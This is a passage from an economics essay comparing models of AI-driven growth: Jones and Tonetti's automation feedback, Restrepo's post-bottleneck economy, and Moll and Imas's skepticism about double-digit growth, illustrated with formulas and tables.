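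In newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040. According to Bayesian Investor, they also lower σ to 0.2. That change alone would slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with a growth rate that the American economy has not sustained since. A better reading is therefore that growth would reach 13 per cent about twenty years after machines start to improve at the simulated rate.

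Growth speeds up slowly because machines are worst at the tasks they have not yet taken over. In the March calibration, machines have to become about 11 times cheaper relative to people before they take over half of the remaining human tasks. This takes about 43 years if machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and wages rise 2 per cent a year. With the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points and wages rising 4.2 per cent a year, it takes about 17 years. Taking over half of the tasks still left takes about as long again, unless research has sped up in the meantime.

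Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from output to research and back to output, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

$$\Phi\approx\frac{g_b+\dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

Here *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines initially take over each year, *g_b* is how fast people improve at a task (0.5 per cent a year), and *g_Y* is the initial growth of total output (3 per cent). If Φ (phi) is above one, growth explodes. Φ is about 2 for computers. For private business its exact value is 0.95, and growth eventually settles at 19 per cent a year, though only after well over a century.

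So the supposedly slow scenario ends close to explosive growth, and a small change in the inputs could produce it. At the historical pace of automation, the threshold under the formula is an elasticity of about a third, barely above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. This makes the model a poor guide to the distant future. Its forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to the inputs, because an explosion with Φ only slightly above one would take a very long time to build up.

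Over a few decades, the pace of automation (*x*) matters more than the elasticity (σ). When workers' share of income is steady, output per worker grows by roughly *x*/(1 − σ) a year, not counting any improvement in how well each task is done.

| Human tasks automated each year | Time for half of them to go | Growth if σ = 0.1 | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
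| 4% | 17 years | 4.4% | 5.7% | 8% |
| 15% | under 5 years | 17% | 21% | 30% |

If machines took over 15 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, and the country built enough machines to do the work, growth would be explosive or close to it at any of these elasticities. The elasticity makes an enormous difference only if automation stops, as it does in the earlier table.

### After the last bottleneck

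Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, instead asks what the economy looks like after AI can do all valuable work. He assumes that enough computing power can reproduce any kind of work, with robots where necessary, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He uses the formal definition of a bottleneck given at the start, and calls all other work supplementary. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, without the price of that work rising out of control. Restrepo's tentative examples of bottlenecks include food, energy, science and national security. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

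Restrepo proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did an essential task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, so assigning computers to it would eventually be worthwhile. This holds even though comparative advantage might seem to favor leaving some essential tasks entirely to people.

From then on, a worker is equivalent to a certain amount of computing power. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

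$$Y=A\,(Q+H)$$

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to reproduce everything people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of it. Before this point, more computers were of little use without more people. Now they add to output by themselves. Suppose computing power grows by 30 per cent a year. When *Q* equals *H*, output grows by 15 per cent a year and workers earn half of it. When *Q* is 100 times *H*, output grows by nearly 30 per cent a year and workers earn 1 per cent.

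Wages stop growing but don't collapse, so workers' share of income tends to zero as output grows. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save, which on average is more than workers earned before AI. People who do supplementary work earn less than automating it would cost, since otherwise someone would automate it.

Restrepo's figures suggest how far away this is. The world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 per cent a year, and has since reached about 10²¹ operations a second. A human brain may perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people would have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as all the world's computers. If the computers' total doubled every year, it would match that of human brains in 13 to 23 years. The comparison is very rough, because a program may need far fewer operations than a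 brain to do the same job.

A growth rate of 29 per cent would count as explosive if output matched it. But for physical work Restrepo's *Q* also has to include energy, and the world's energy supply has never grown nearly that fast. The model therefore moves the bottleneck from people to whatever limits the supply of computers, robots and power. He finds that automating research does not make growth infinite, but this partly reflects his assumption that computing power grows at the same pace regardless of how much output is available to invest in it.

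### Ten per cent within fifteen years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows output to explode too. But they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in rich countries within the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

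They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, which already sounds high. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Comparing levels is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it does not show that the larger figures are wrong.

Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together:

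- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, not on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

All five conditions except the one about cyberattacks would have been familiar in the 1960s. They are not independent, because cheap and capable robots would help with several of them at once. If each had a 60 per cent chance, all five would therefore hold more often than the 8 per cent of the time that independence would imply. Growth of 10 per cent also doesn't need every condition to hold in full. In the earlier example based on Baumol's model, growth started above 20 per cent although a tenth of workers never became more productive. In Restrepo's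 model, growth needs no technological progress beyond more computing power. Only the first condition is close to essential for growth of this size.

By contrast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that a limit on how much AI can raise output does not rule out explosive growth, because even a limited gain means very fast growth if it arrives quickly. They called explosive growth plausible but did not think the evidence justified high confidence in it. The table applies their argument to the gains calculated above for an elasticity of 0.3.

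| Total gain in output | Extra growth a year if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 times (a third automated, freed inputs idle) | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 1.8 times (a third automated, freed inputs move) | 6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 3.6 times (95% automated, freed inputs idle) | 14% | 7% | 3.3% |
| 72 times (95% automated, freed inputs move) | 53% | 24% | 11% |

Erdil and Besiroglu are right that a cap on output is compatible with explosive growth, but only if the cap is high. Automating a third of the work would not bring double-digit growth over a decade, even if everyone who lost a job found an equally useful one. Moll and Imas's baseline fits that outcome reasonably well.

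By ChatGPT's estimate, people still do 19 per cent of tasks. For automation to be nearly complete by 2040, with that share down to 1 per cent, about 21 per cent of the remaining human tasks would have to be automated each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, output per worker would then grow by about 30 per cent a year. So someone who thinks full automation by 2040 is as likely as not can't easily agree that growth above 10 per cent by 2041 is extremely unlikely.

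Some forecasts are even lower than Moll and Imas's baseline. According to Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and found that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, where Acemoglu had found less than 0.1. Both estimates date from 2024, when AI could do much less.

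### Which tasks, and how soon

The sharpest disagreement is about physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still rewire old buildings, run kindergartens and help patients with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. That prediction depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of this decade and on the remaining obstacles being ordinary hardware engineering.

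Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, because they have still not replaced most drivers more than twenty years after a driverless race in the desert in 2005. The example is fair for physical work, where mistakes can kill and companies have to build every machine, but it is less relevant to work on a computer.

Another disagreement is over whether the past pace of automation is a good guide to the future. The 1.7 per cent a year comes from decades in which engineers had to design a machine or write a program for each task. That pace is a sensible guide if AI must also be built task by task, but if one system can learn many tasks, many may be automated at once. Anthropic estimates that the human share of its own research work fell by about a quarter in six months, which is far faster than anything in the historical data, though the estimate covers one unusual company. Growth could also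 be faster than in the model if firms aimed their research at the slowest tasks, as the manufacturers in Rosenberg's examples did.

The two models also differ on the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti make every task essential, and their list of work that may stay with people includes professional sport. In their model, if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, workers' share of income eventually rises towards 100 per cent and growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. Restrepo would probably call sport supplementary. On that view, the number of matches would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and workers' share would fall towards zero. Baumol's result likewise depended on how far people shift their spending towards work where productivity grows slowly.

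It will be a long time before growth figures show which of these is right. At the historical pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti's simulated economies grow almost identically for about 75 years, whether or not people keep doing some tasks forever. Statistical agencies could measure the pace of automation much sooner by asking a fixed sample of firms every year which tasks people still do and how many hours those tasks take. Economists would then not have to ask ChatGPT for this information.
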